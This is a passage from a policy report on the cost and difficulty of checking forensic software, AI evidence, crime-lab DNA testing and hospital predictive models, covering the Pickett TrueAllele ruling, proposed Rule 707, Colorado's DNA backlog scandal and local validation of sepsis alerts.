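| Setting | Time and place chosen by the company, with a supervisor and video recording | A stand-alone computer supplied by the company |
| Records | Handwritten notes only, which the company would keep | Notes, software tools and screenshots for the expert's report |
| Competitors | Excluded | Excluded |
| Breach | The expert liable for all consequences, including an automatic $1,000,000 fine | Civil and criminal sanctions |

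The company later agreed to let the expert keep the notes, but it still insisted on the liability clause and the ban on other ways of recording the inspection. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, objected that he couldn't run the code or email colleagues in biology and statistics about it. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The trial judge refused the defence's request in June 2020, after at least seven postponements for negotiation.

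The Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It held that when the state relies on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need can inspect the source code and the records of its design, testing and bugs under a protective order. To decide whether the defendant has shown that need, a judge considers how specific the request is, how far expert testimony supports it, whether an order can protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. The court found that Pickett had met this test.

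The results of earlier outside reviews of similar programs influenced the judges. Adams had reviewed the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. According to Upturn, he found coding errors and saw that the program did not carry out the method its validation studies had tested. The city stopped using it. Adams's review also makes Perlin's figure of eight and a half years a poor guide to what a useful review costs, because a reviewer can concentrate on the parts of the code that matter most and test the rest by running it.

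The court's opinion also mentions errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. STRmix (2021) responded that some statements about its software in the supporting briefs were incorrect, and prosecutors in a later New Jersey murder case accused a defence expert of misrepresenting the same history. Because that history is disputed, the New York program is the safer example.

Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021) reports that within two weeks of the ruling, prosecutors asked the Appellate Division to reconsider, arguing that the opinion relied on incorrect information. They also took their objections to the state's Supreme Court. The February ruling had not decided whether TrueAllele is reliable, and only allowed the defence to investigate that at its own expense.

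Reviewing source code is a fixed cost, so it would be cheapest to do it once and publish the result. But even the order Pickett's own lawyers proposed would have kept the material under seal and let them use the code only for his defence. The next defendant's lawyers may therefore have to request the same access and pay for the review again.

### What defenders told researchers

Pickett had unusual support. Six outside briefs backed his request, and Sidley Austin, a large commercial law firm, helped write one of them. Jin and Salehi studied more typical experiences by interviewing 17 people in public defence, including defenders, other lawyers with relevant expertise, and technical staff in defender offices.

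Many of the difficulties public defenders describe begin with access, because developers and police control what the defence can learn about how a program works, how it was tested and how it was used in a case. In face recognition, for example, a police officer picks a photograph of the unknown person, sometimes edits it, chooses a database to search, and looks through a list of candidates for a possible match. An error can enter at each step, so knowing the software's accuracy on good photographs may be of little use. Many departments also treat the match as a lead and not as evidence, so the search may never come up at trial.

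Judges and jurors can be another obstacle, as interviewees found that they tended to accept the output of forensic software without much question. This makes the software harder to challenge because the defence must first persuade the judge that there is something to examine, then explain the flaw to people who expect the computer to be right. Defenders depended heavily on outside experts and knowledgeable colleagues for tasks ranging from working out which documents to request to explaining the findings in court. But they struggled to find experts who were available and willing to work for the defence, and their offices couldn't afford to hire any permanently.

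Several interviewees had also seen prosecutors or software companies withdraw the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine it closely. This can be a victory for the client, but nobody then examines the program, which stays in use against other defendants. In terms of the decision rule, the prosecution faces scrutiny only in the few cases where a lawyer pushes hard enough, and even then can avoid it by giving up one piece of evidence.

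Jin and Salehi's interviews can't show how often this happens, because seventeen people are enough to identify kinds of problem but not to estimate their frequency. People who had a bad experience with forensic software may also be keener to talk about it. All the interviewees were on the defence side, and a prosecutor might say that the evidence was no longer needed, or that a long dispute over source code would have delayed the trial too much. The study is best read as a list of what can go wrong, though the dispute over TrueAllele independently confirms much of what it found about access.

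### When a court must pay for an expert

The Expert Institute, a company that finds expert witnesses for lawyers, has put their average fee across all fields at $356 an hour for reviewing a case and $478 an hour for testifying at trial. At the review rate, Perlin's 17,000 hours would cost about $6 million. A more realistic review of 100 hours would cost $35,600, which is still a large sum for an office whose lawyers have two hours for some clients.

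The right to a lawyer does not automatically include the right to an expert. *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) involved a man charged with murder whose only defence was insanity. The state had refused to provide him with a psychiatrist. The Supreme Court weighed the defendant's interest in a fair trial, the cost to the state, and how much an expert would reduce the risk of error. It ruled that when a defendant shows that sanity is likely to be a significant factor at trial, the state must provide access to a competent psychiatrist who can examine the defendant and help prepare the defence. The defendant has no right to choose the psychiatrist.

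The Supreme Court has never set out a similar right to other kinds of expert. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi*, decided the same year, it upheld a refusal to pay for fingerprint and ballistics experts because the defendant had given little reason to think they would help. Many lower courts do apply *Ake* beyond psychiatry, but they usually want the defence to explain what the expert would do and why the trial would be unfair without one. Defence lawyers will find it hard to explain what might be wrong with a DNA program without help from someone who understands the software. The *Pickett* test has the same weakness. Pickett's lawyers met it with a detailed declaration from Adams, whom they had already retained.

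Even when a court agrees to pay, it may not pay enough. Federal law sets a basic limit of $2,400 per expert, which rises with federal pay. Without those increases, the limit covers less than seven hours of case review at the average rate. The court can exceed it only if the trial judge certifies that the work is unusual in character or length and the chief judge of the circuit approves.

*Hinton v. Alabama* (2014) shows how much damage a low budget can do. Anthony Ray Hinton was charged with two murders, and the prosecution's case rested on matching bullets to his mother's revolver. His lawyer believed the law allowed no more than $1,000 for an expert and found only one person who would testify for that amount, a man with sight in one eye who had struggled to use the laboratory's microscope. The jury convicted Hinton and the judge sentenced him to death. But Alabama had already removed the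 limit, and the Supreme Court held that the lawyer had performed deficiently by failing to look up the law and ask for more money. In 2015, after their own experts could not match the bullets to the gun, prosecutors dropped the case against Hinton, who had spent almost thirty years in prison.

### Proposed Rule 707

American rules of evidence already require a testifying expert to show that the methods behind an opinion, including any AI, are reliable. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that when no expert testifies, no rule clearly stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

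The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In June 2025 its parent committee voted to publish the draft for comment, and only the Justice Department was opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The advisory committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule for now and rewrote it for further study.

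Under the rewritten text, the side offering AI output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It would ordinarily need an expert to do so, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing side and outside evaluators can get access to it.

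Some objectors saw no need for a rule yet. In testimony published by the U.S. Courts (2026), one witness thought it unlikely that lawyers would offer AI conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that lawyers were already doing so, especially in criminal cases. Many commentators found the original phrase "machine-generated" too broad, and the rewritten text refers to artificial intelligence instead. Commentators also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit AI output without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would encourage unreliable evidence, presumably because it would allow parties to submit AI output without an expert. But the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule (ACTL) as a way to stop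 parties from using AI to avoid the tests that human experts face.

Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally prevents witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to AI output. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law was suitable, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin thinks the exceptions that courts have developed for human statements would still help them separate good AI evidence from bad.

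Rule 707 has no legal force and may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* reported in May 2026 that the earliest it could do so was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about the burden on litigators.

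Even if it took effect, the rule would do little for a defendant in Pickett's position. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA as an example of the evidence the committee had in mind, but Rule 707 would not have applied to TrueAllele's results because an expert, Perlin, presented them. State courts, which handle most criminal cases, also have their own rules of evidence. Where the rule did apply, it would usefully make the prosecution bear the initial cost of proof, but the defence would still need its own expert to challenge the prosecution's. The rule would also bind defendants, so a public defender who wanted to show the jury an AI system's analysis of a video would ordinarily have to pay for an expert too.

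### Police reports drafted by AI

Some police officers now use AI to write their reports. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft for the officer to edit and sign. Prosecutors rely on these reports to decide on charges, and the defence uses them to test an officer's memory at trial. If a report contains a damaging phrase, the defence lawyer needs to know whether it came from the officer's memory or from the AI model.

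A lawyer can easily check whether the officer or the software wrote a phrase by comparing the first draft with the signed report, if somebody has kept the draft. Axon designed Draft One not to keep it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to disclose the use of AI on the report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. They must also record who used the tool and which footage it drew on. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclosure and the officer's certification that the report is accurate, but does not require police to keep the draft. Storing a text file costs a police force almost nothing. Without the draft, a lawyer would have to compare the whole recording with the report, and still might not discover who wrote the phrase.

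### AI tools for the defence

Defence offices could use AI themselves. The prosecution must hand over much of its evidence before trial, a process called discovery, and even a routine case can now include gigabytes of video, audio and text. Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026) summarises a survey of prosecutors and defence lawyers by Jenia Turner, a law professor at Southern Methodist University. The lawyers surveyed use AI cautiously, mostly for tasks where they see little risk or can review the results themselves.

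Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people, nearly all current or former defenders, who also thought AI was most promising for sorting through evidence. Ten of them had never used it professionally. They worried about confidentiality, poor results and cost. One needed county approval for any new technology, and another, a private lawyer who takes public defence cases, couldn't afford even an ordinary subscription to Westlaw, a legal database. The group was small and made up of volunteers, and the researchers had to write to more than 150 lawyers to find them.

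Cheong and colleagues call it simplistic to claim that a lawyer must manually verify every AI output, because public defence involves many different tasks, but their interviewees wanted human verification to be mandatory. Both positions are partly right for evidence review. Suppose an AI tool searches 100 hours of body-camera footage and flags ten short passages as helpful to the defence. A lawyer can watch all ten in less than an hour and should do so before relying on them. But someone would have to watch the rest of the footage to learn whether the tool missed anything, and the tool would then have saved no time.

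The misses are also the more dangerous errors. Turner warns that a prosecutor whose AI tool overlooks evidence of innocence may violate due process, and that a defence lawyer who defers too much to one may be giving constitutionally inadequate help. In both cases the defendant bears most of the loss. Defenders could watch a random sample of the unflagged footage to estimate how much the tool misses, but they are too busy to do this for every case and every new version. Cheong and colleagues want researchers to build tests based on real public defence work, which would let many offices share the cost of one evaluation. Turner argues for stricter regulation and public investment to make the tools reliable and widely available.

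## Crime laboratories and their backlogs

Public crime laboratories examine evidence for the police and the courts, mostly at taxpayers' expense. They have measured their caseloads, costs and delays for many years, which few organisations that check AI outputs have done. Their records show what can happen when a government offers expert work to every police force that asks and demand outgrows the staff.

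Crime laboratories are an imperfect comparison for AI checking because much of their work is physical. A DNA scientist searches clothing for bodily fluids, cuts out a sample, extracts the DNA and runs it through machines. Checking a legal brief or a hiring score involves none of these steps. But DNA scientists in Colorado spend about half their time interpreting data on a computer and writing reports, and a second scientist then reviews each report. This work is much closer to checking an AI output, and it also depends on people who take years to train.

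### How Colorado fell behind

The Colorado Bureau of Investigation runs four laboratories, which test evidence free for any police force in the state. In mid-2022 its turnaround time for DNA evidence, from submission to reported results, was 145 days and rising, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026). The legislature had already agreed to pay for more scientists, but two experienced scientists resigned and seven others took extended leave during 2023. By the middle of that year, turnaround had reached 281 days.

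In September 2023 an intern working on a data analysis project found that data was missing from an old case. The scientist responsible, Yvonne "Missy" Woods, had been at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years and had worked on about 10,800 DNA cases. The bureau decided to review all of them, partly because it risked losing its accreditation, and with it access to the national DNA database, CODIS. Only its own DNA scientists could do the review, so most of them stopped testing new evidence in November and December 2023. The review took up about half their time in 2024 and delayed the training of new staff.

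By February 2025 the backlog was 2,448 DNA cases, of which 1,462 involved sexual assault. Colorado counts every unfinished case as backlog, however recently the police submitted it. Sixteen scientists were working on cases and another 15 were in training. The 80th-percentile turnaround was 527 days for all DNA cases and 560 for sexual assaults, meaning that four out of five recently completed cases had taken that long or less.

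The accusations against Woods were still unproven when the auditors published their report in February 2026. She pleaded guilty to four felonies that June (ABC News, *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal*, 2026), and on 8 September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. According to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026), an arrest affidavit alleged that she had told investigators she changed data to finish cases faster. A court has overturned at least one murder conviction because of her misconduct. The defendant, Michael Clark, left prison in 2025, and prosecutors said they would seek to retry him.

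The bureau had earlier chances to find the problem. A colleague questioned Woods's testing in 2014, and in 2018 the bureau temporarily took her off DNA cases after she was accused of manipulating data. Its director now accepts that it missed signs for years (Vaccarelli, 2026, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*). The American Civil Liberties Union alleges a cover-up (CBS News, *ACLU alleges years-long cover-up in Colorado DNA scandal*).

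It is unclear why routine review did not stop her. One possible reason is that a reviewer working from the case file can't easily notice that data has been deleted from it. The auditors excluded the misconduct and the bureau's review of it from their work to avoid interfering with the prosecution.

### What the review cost

The auditors do not say how many hours the review took, but their account allows a rough estimate. If 16 scientists worked only on the review for the last two months of 2023 and spent half of 2024 on it, it took about 10.7 working years, or two hours for each of the 10,800 cases. The bureau expects a scientist to finish 90 to 100 new cases a year, or more than 20 hours per case. By this estimate, reviewing an old file took about a tenth as long as testing new evidence.

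Even so, the same scientists could have tested about 1,000 new cases in that time. The bureau concluded that the misconduct had affected about 1,000 old cases, so it gave up testing roughly one new case for each affected case it found.

A small random check would have cost far less than the response to the misconduct, which state officials have said could cost more than $11 million, according to ABC News. If a supervisor had picked 30 of Woods's files at random in 2018, the sample would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one affected file, and checking it would have taken 60 hours at two hours per file. This assumes that the reviewer would have recognised the problem and that about 9% of her files up to then were affected, the same share as in the full review of her career, but even a much larger sample would have cost little compared with the response.

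### The retesting money that nobody used

The legislature provided a one-time sum of about $7.4 million, with $3 million for private laboratories to retest Woods's cases and $4.4 million to reimburse district attorneys for reviewing convictions and holding new trials. The bureau received few requests for retesting in the 2025 fiscal year, and almost all of the $3 million went unspent. The legislature then let the bureau use that money to send other backlogged cases to private laboratories.

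The lack of requests is weak evidence that few people needed a retest. According to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor, the bureau gave its list of affected cases only in September 2025 to district attorneys, who had until December to tell the defendants. The legislature had reassigned the money earlier that year, when many of the people with the most to gain from a retest would not have known they had a reason to ask for one.

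Demand for retesting may still come. The bureau expects to retest fewer than half of the affected cases, but it has no firm estimate. The two state offices that represent more than 80% of criminal defendants in Colorado between them expect to appeal a substantial number of cases, and asked for $2 million to review the files and bring the appeals. At the price Colorado has been paying private laboratories, 500 retests would cost about $1 million, but the fund for them no longer exists.

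### Outsourcing still needs the bureau's own scientists

Private laboratories charged about $2,000 per case on average, and by the end of 2025 they had finished 1,304 sexual assault cases. For a time they did most of this work. In August 2025 they processed 218 of the 256 kits completed that month, according to KRDO (2025). (A kit holds the swabs that medical staff take from a victim's body.)

Besides paying the fee, the bureau has to prepare the evidence, review the private laboratory's results and enter any usable profile into CODIS, because FBI rules don't allow a private laboratory to enter profiles itself. Seven scientists did this work instead of their own testing for most of 2025. At 100 cases each for a full year, they could have finished up to 700 cases themselves. On that assumption, Colorado paid about $2.6 million for a net gain of perhaps 600 cases, or about $4,300 per extra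 case.

Outsourcing can also be slow to arrange. The bureau normally needs at least six months to sign a contract, though in 2025 it got an exception because it had recently used the same companies. To get a standard price, it had to restrict the work to cases with a sexual assault kit. Its managers concluded that outsourcing was necessary to clear a large backlog but hiring their own scientists works better in the long run.

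Average turnaround for sexual assault cases fell from 450 days in June 2025 to 190 in January 2026, but then progress nearly stopped. In late July the average was 185 days, although the bureau had expected to reach 111 by then (Metzger, 2026, *Colorado's rape kit backlog is improving, but falling months behind schedule*, Westword). At the end of June, 493 sexual assault cases were still in the backlog.

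State law sets a goal of 60 days. Until 2025 the goal was six months, and the legislature shortened it when the bureau was taking more than a year. The law requires laboratories only to "endeavor" to meet the goal, subject to their capacity, funding and staff. The bureau doesn't expect to meet it with its existing resources.

### How long a case waits

If a laboratory takes cases in order and finishes them at a steady rate, a new case has to wait for everything ahead of it. The waiting time *W*, in years, is roughly

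*W* = *B* / *C*,

where *B* is the backlog and *C* is the number of cases the laboratory finishes in a year. Colorado had 2,448 DNA cases in its backlog in February 2025 and finished 3,651 over the whole year. That gives 0.67 years, or about 245 days.

But the total of 3,651 almost certainly includes the outsourced cases. The bureau had 16 scientists working on cases early in the year and 19 at the end, and at 100 cases each they would finish fewer than 2,000. Leaving out the 1,304 outsourced cases reduces *C* to 2,347 and raises the wait to about 380 days.

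The change in the backlog suggests an even longer wait. Between the end of February and the end of December 2025, the backlog fell by 989 cases while about 1,800 new ones arrived, so roughly 2,790 cases must have left the queue. Private laboratories accounted for 1,304 of them, which leaves about 1,490 for the bureau's own scientists, or around 1,800 a year. At that rate, the wait would be about 500 days. The estimates may differ because the bureau's case system can create two records when different scientists handle two stages of one case. If the bureau had never outsourced, the wait would have been somewhat shorter than 500 days, because seven of its scientists would have been free to test cases.

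By the same formula, the bureau will have little spare capacity once the outsourcing ends. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor estimates that 26 trained scientists could finish at most about 217 DNA cases a month in 2026 if they work at the rate managers expect. With about 180 new cases arriving each month, the backlog would shrink by about 37 a month. At that pace, the 859 cases that the auditors expected to remain after outsourcing would take almost two years to clear.

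New cases may rise above 180 a month, however. In 2023 police forces submitted an average of 247 a month, and the auditors suggest that the long waits may have discouraged some forces since. Staff at local laboratories expect the police to send more cases to the bureau if it speeds up. Because the bureau charges nothing, the delay probably limits demand as a price would. If submissions returned to their 2023 level, the backlog would grow by 30 cases a month even with all 26 scientists at work.

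Replacing staff is also slow. A new DNA scientist needs about two years of training before working on cases independently, and even an experienced recruit typically needs a year to qualify on the bureau's equipment. The bureau hopes to have 31 scientists on its ordinary caseload by late 2027. If 10% of them left every year, it would have to replace three a year and would always have about six in training. Its capacity would be about 19% lower than if all 31 were fully trained, and the time senior scientists spend teaching would reduce it further.

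Backlog figures from different states are hard to compare because states define a backlog differently. Arizona counts a DNA case as backlogged only after 60 days. The Arizona Department of Public Safety (2026) reported 131 such cases and an average turnaround of 59 days. Under Colorado's definition, a laboratory that received 200 cases a month and finished each one in exactly 60 days would report a backlog of about 400.

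Dividing the backlog by the number of cases finished per month gives a fairer comparison, provided the laboratories define the backlog in the same way. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that funds much of this work, publishes this ratio for laboratories that receive its DNA grants. The lowest ratio in the 2021 grant year was 0.06, or about two days' work. Colorado's backlog in February 2025 was about eight months' work, even at the rate the state reached with private help.

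### Why delays grew in other laboratories

Colorado's scandal was unusual, but its delays were not. Project FORESIGHT, based at West Virginia University, has collected laboratories' figures on cost, staffing and speed for more than 15 years. Speaker (2026), in *Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2024-2025*, covers more than 180 laboratories and laboratory systems, most of them American. The report gives these average yearly changes between the 2018 and 2025 fiscal years:

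| Type of work | Cases submitted | Cases finished per staff member | Staff | Turnaround time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA casework | +13.9% | +7.6% | +5.5% | +9.6% |
| Drug analysis | +14.0% | +12.6% | +0.9% | +15.1% |
| Firearms | +20.6% | +21.5% | −1.6% | +13.4% |
| Fingerprint identification | −4.0% | +0.2% | −3.1% | +14.5% |

DNA laboratories hired more people and each person completed more work, yet turnaround time still grew by 9.6% a year, which would nearly double it over seven years. Speaker attributes this to staffing not keeping up with demand. Even a small shortfall matters because unfinished cases accumulate. A laboratory that receives 1,000 cases a year and finishes 950 will have 350 extra cases waiting after seven years, which adds more than four months to the wait.

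The growth rates for submissions and productivity are probably too high. Speaker averages the yearly percentage changes, which exaggerates growth when the numbers swing, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a laboratory's submissions halve one year and double the next, the average of −50% and +100% is +25%, although submissions are back where they started. The figures for staff and turnaround don't have this problem because Speaker uses a compound rate for them.

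Laboratories received fewer fingerprint cases each year, and their staff numbers fell slightly more slowly than cases did, but turnaround time still rose by 14.5% a year. Rising demand doesn't explain that increase either. The cases may have become harder, or managers may have moved fingerprint examiners to other urgent work, but the report does not establish which.

### What a case costs at different caseloads

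The median laboratory spent $1,695 on a DNA case, $2,463 on a digital evidence case and $186 on a blood alcohol case. These medians hide a large advantage of size. Speaker fits a curve to the laboratories' data to estimate what an efficient one would spend per case at each caseload:

| Cases a year | Blood alcohol | DNA casework | Digital evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $626 | $3,747 | $3,895 |
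| 500 | $344 | $2,459 | $1,710 |
| 1,000 | $265 | $2,051 | $1,199 |
| 4,500 | $152 | $1,383 | $555 |
| 10,500 | $111 | $1,108 | outside the estimated range |

Doubling the caseload lowers the cost per case by about 23% for blood alcohol, 17% for DNA and 30% for digital evidence. A digital evidence section with ten times the cases of another would spend only about three times as much in total. These are real examples of the pattern in the invented hiring-software case at the start of this report, where only the large user found checking worthwhile.

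Small caseloads are normal in digital evidence, where the median laboratory handles 273 cases a year and a quarter of laboratories handle fewer than 78. On Speaker's curve, an efficient laboratory with 80 cases would spend about $4,370 on each, while one with 500 would spend $1,710. A small county that sets up its own section to examine phones would probably pay far more per phone than a state laboratory, even if its staff were just as efficient.

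Laboratories pay some of the fixed cost again whenever their technology changes. FBI standards require a DNA laboratory to validate changes to its equipment or software, which takes a lot of staff time. Colorado still uses some DNA instruments whose makers no longer update the software to work with the newest version of Windows. One workaround is to disconnect these machines from the network, but scientists then cannot reach the data from outside the laboratory. Users of AI systems may have to pay for revalidation more often, since developers can update a model several times a year.

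The curves are less reliable at the largest caseloads. For drug analysis, Speaker's table lists a cost of $177 per case at 52,500 cases a year, and a productivity of 283 cases per staff member. But median pay and benefits in that field are about $109,000 per person, so staff costs alone would be about $386 per case, and the two estimates can't both be right. The figures in the table above are consistent when checked the same way.

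The curves also compare different laboratories in a single year, so merging two small laboratories might not save the whole difference in cost per case. The merged laboratory would have to transport evidence further and send its scientists to more distant courts. Laboratories join the project voluntarily, and Colorado's state laboratories did not submit data. The Colorado bureau may therefore spend more than the $1,658 per case that an efficient laboratory with about 2,250 DNA cases a year would spend.

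### What federal grants pay for

Federal money provided about 7% of the revenue of the Colorado bureau's forensic section in the 2025 fiscal year ($1.8 million of $26.9 million). The main grant for DNA work comes from the Bureau of Justice Assistance's DNA Capacity Enhancement for Backlog Reduction programme. According to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor, the bureau's award fell from $893,156 in the 2022 federal fiscal year to $820,920 in 2023 and $627,214 in 2024, a drop of 30% in two years. The bureau had until September 2026 to spend the 2024 award.

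The $627,214 grant would pay private laboratories to test about 314 cases at $2,000 each, which is less than two months of Colorado's DNA submissions. The state can also use the grant for other purposes, such as overtime and the purchase and validation of new instruments. The state has also paid a university in Florida to help train scientists.

Each award lasts two years, about as long as it takes to train one DNA scientist. A laboratory that hired someone with the grant would lose the funding around when that person could start working on cases alone. Overtime, machines and outsourcing are safer uses of temporary money, but they do little to increase the number of qualified people. Colorado has paid for its additional scientists mainly with permanent state funding.

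The bureau also receives two smaller kinds of federal grant, neither of which directly supports DNA testing. The Coverdell programme pays for overtime, continuing education in other forensic fields and tests of examiners' competence. A Justice Assistance Grant supports work on fingerprints and firearms.

### Suspected AI-made images and recordings

Digital evidence sections may also have to determine whether a photograph, video or voice recording is genuine. The best starting point is the original file on the device that supposedly made it. An examiner can compare the file's structure and metadata with those of test recordings from the same model of phone. Each camera sensor also leaves a faint pattern of noise in its pictures, so an examiner with access to the camera can look for that pattern in the disputed image. Some audio recordings contain a hum from the electricity supply, whose small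 changes in frequency can help to date the recording.

These methods are much weaker when the laboratory has only a copy. Social media and messaging services often remove metadata and compress files, which damages the other traces. Some AI tools attach a signed record of origin or an invisible watermark, and finding one can quickly settle whether AI made the file. The absence of a mark shows very little, because many tools don't add one and people can often remove it.

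Detection software is cheaper because it scores a file in seconds, but the result can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the files a laboratory receives are AI-made, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of genuine files. Out of 10,000 files, it would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 490, so only 28% of the flagged files would be AI-made. A laboratory would need to test the detector on the kinds of files it receives, and repeat the test as new AI generators appear. Once the error rate is known, the software could help examiners choose which files to study first, but it would be a poor basis for testimony on its own.

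Most laboratories have few people to do the more careful work. In Speaker's data, the median laboratory that reports video work has 1.9 staff for it and handles about 40 video cases a year. Half of these laboratories take 46 days or more to finish a video case, and a quarter take at least 125. Digital examiners spend about two-thirds of their time on casework and roughly 8% on training and continuing education, which has to cover new devices as well as new kinds of forgery.

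If police or prosecutors asked such a laboratory to authenticate one extra recording a week, and each took 20 hours (an assumption), the work would use about two-fifths of the video staff's casework time. The actual demand is hard to judge because FORESIGHT sorts digital cases by type of device or media and does not count authentication requests separately.

In a unit this small, one person can make a large difference. The Arkansas State Crime Laboratory (2026) announced in July that it had cleared a backlog of phone examinations that had caused months-long waits. It had changed its workflow and hired one more digital examiner in July 2024, a hire it called critical. By June 2026 it had assigned every phone to an examiner, and none of the cases dated from before March.

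## Hospitals that must test AI on their own patients

DNA laboratories must validate new software before using it on casework, but hospitals often skip the equivalent step for models that predict a patient's risk of problems such as falls or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes this step, called local evaluation or local validation, as checking how well a model performs in a particular hospital. Experts consider it essential because a model that performs well elsewhere may not perform well there.

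### Why a model can fail in a new hospital

A predictive model learns from the records of particular hospitals, and those records reflect how the staff work as well as how ill the patients are. A model may learn that patients tend to get worse after a doctor orders a certain blood test. In a hospital that orders the test for everybody, the order does not help predict who will get worse. Hospitals also differ in how they code diagnoses and in their patients' ages and illnesses.

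In a well-known 2021 study, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis alert from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on their own hospital's patients. The alert missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it went off for 18% of all patients. Epic has since revised the model.

A model can also become less useful without becoming less accurate. Suppose a sepsis model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis, it would produce 170 alerts per 1,000 patients, 80 of them real. In a hospital where only 2% develop it, the model would produce 114 alerts, 16 of them real, so nurses would answer about seven alerts for each real case instead of about two.

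### The steps of local validation

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble past cases | Extract old records and establish which patients really had the condition | Data engineer, and clinicians to read charts |
| Run the model silently | Score current patients without showing anyone the results | Staff who run the record system |
| Compare with outcomes | Count missed cases and false alarms, overall and by patient group | Statistician or data scientist |
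| Set a threshold | Choose the risk score that triggers an alert | The doctors and nurses who will respond, with the data scientist |
| Monitor for change | Repeat the comparison regularly and after each update | Data scientist and a responsible clinician |

The data engineer has to reconstruct what the record contained at the moment of each prediction. If a diagnosis that a doctor entered on Friday is included in the data for Wednesday, the model will look much better than it is. The silent run guards against this mistake because it uses live data. Nobody sees the alerts during the run, so the alerts can't affect patients' treatment and distort the comparison.

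Monitoring is harder once the alerts are switched on. If a patient receives antibiotics because of an alert and never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data, so alerts that prevent sepsis may appear less accurate than they are.

Most of this work is a fixed cost. If clinicians read 300 charts at ten minutes each (both figures are assumptions), they spend 50 hours before the statistician can start, whether the hospital has 30 beds or 1,000.

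Small hospitals have a further problem that money can't solve, which is a shortage of patients. To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

cases of sepsis. If 2% of patients develop it, that means 3,100 patients. Measuring the rate equally well in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients takes 31,000. A hospital with 1,500 admissions a year would need about two years for the overall figure and more than twenty for the group, by which time the developer would long since have replaced the model.

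### How many hospitals test

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey in *Health Affairs*. The sample was 2,425 acute care hospitals, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias*. Sixty-five percent of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of American hospitals were therefore using predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

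Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test, as were members of larger health systems and hospitals that had built their own models. Fixed costs could explain this pattern, but the survey can't separate the effect of money from that of expertise, because a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. Most hospitals can't build their own models. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals using models had some from the company that supplies their electronic health records.

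In a later survey wave, ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital can therefore be counted as testing its AI even if it leaves much of the AI it uses unchecked. Both surveys also rely on self-reports, and hospitals may count anything from a full study to a quick look as an evaluation.

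ASTP found that small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt predictive AI. For now, this limits the harm from their lack of testing capacity. That may not last, because it costs a hospital little extra to start using a model that comes with its record system.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

However much a hospital tests an AI, a doctor or nurse still has to judge each output, and this check is useful only to the extent that it catches errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest evidence. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

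| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

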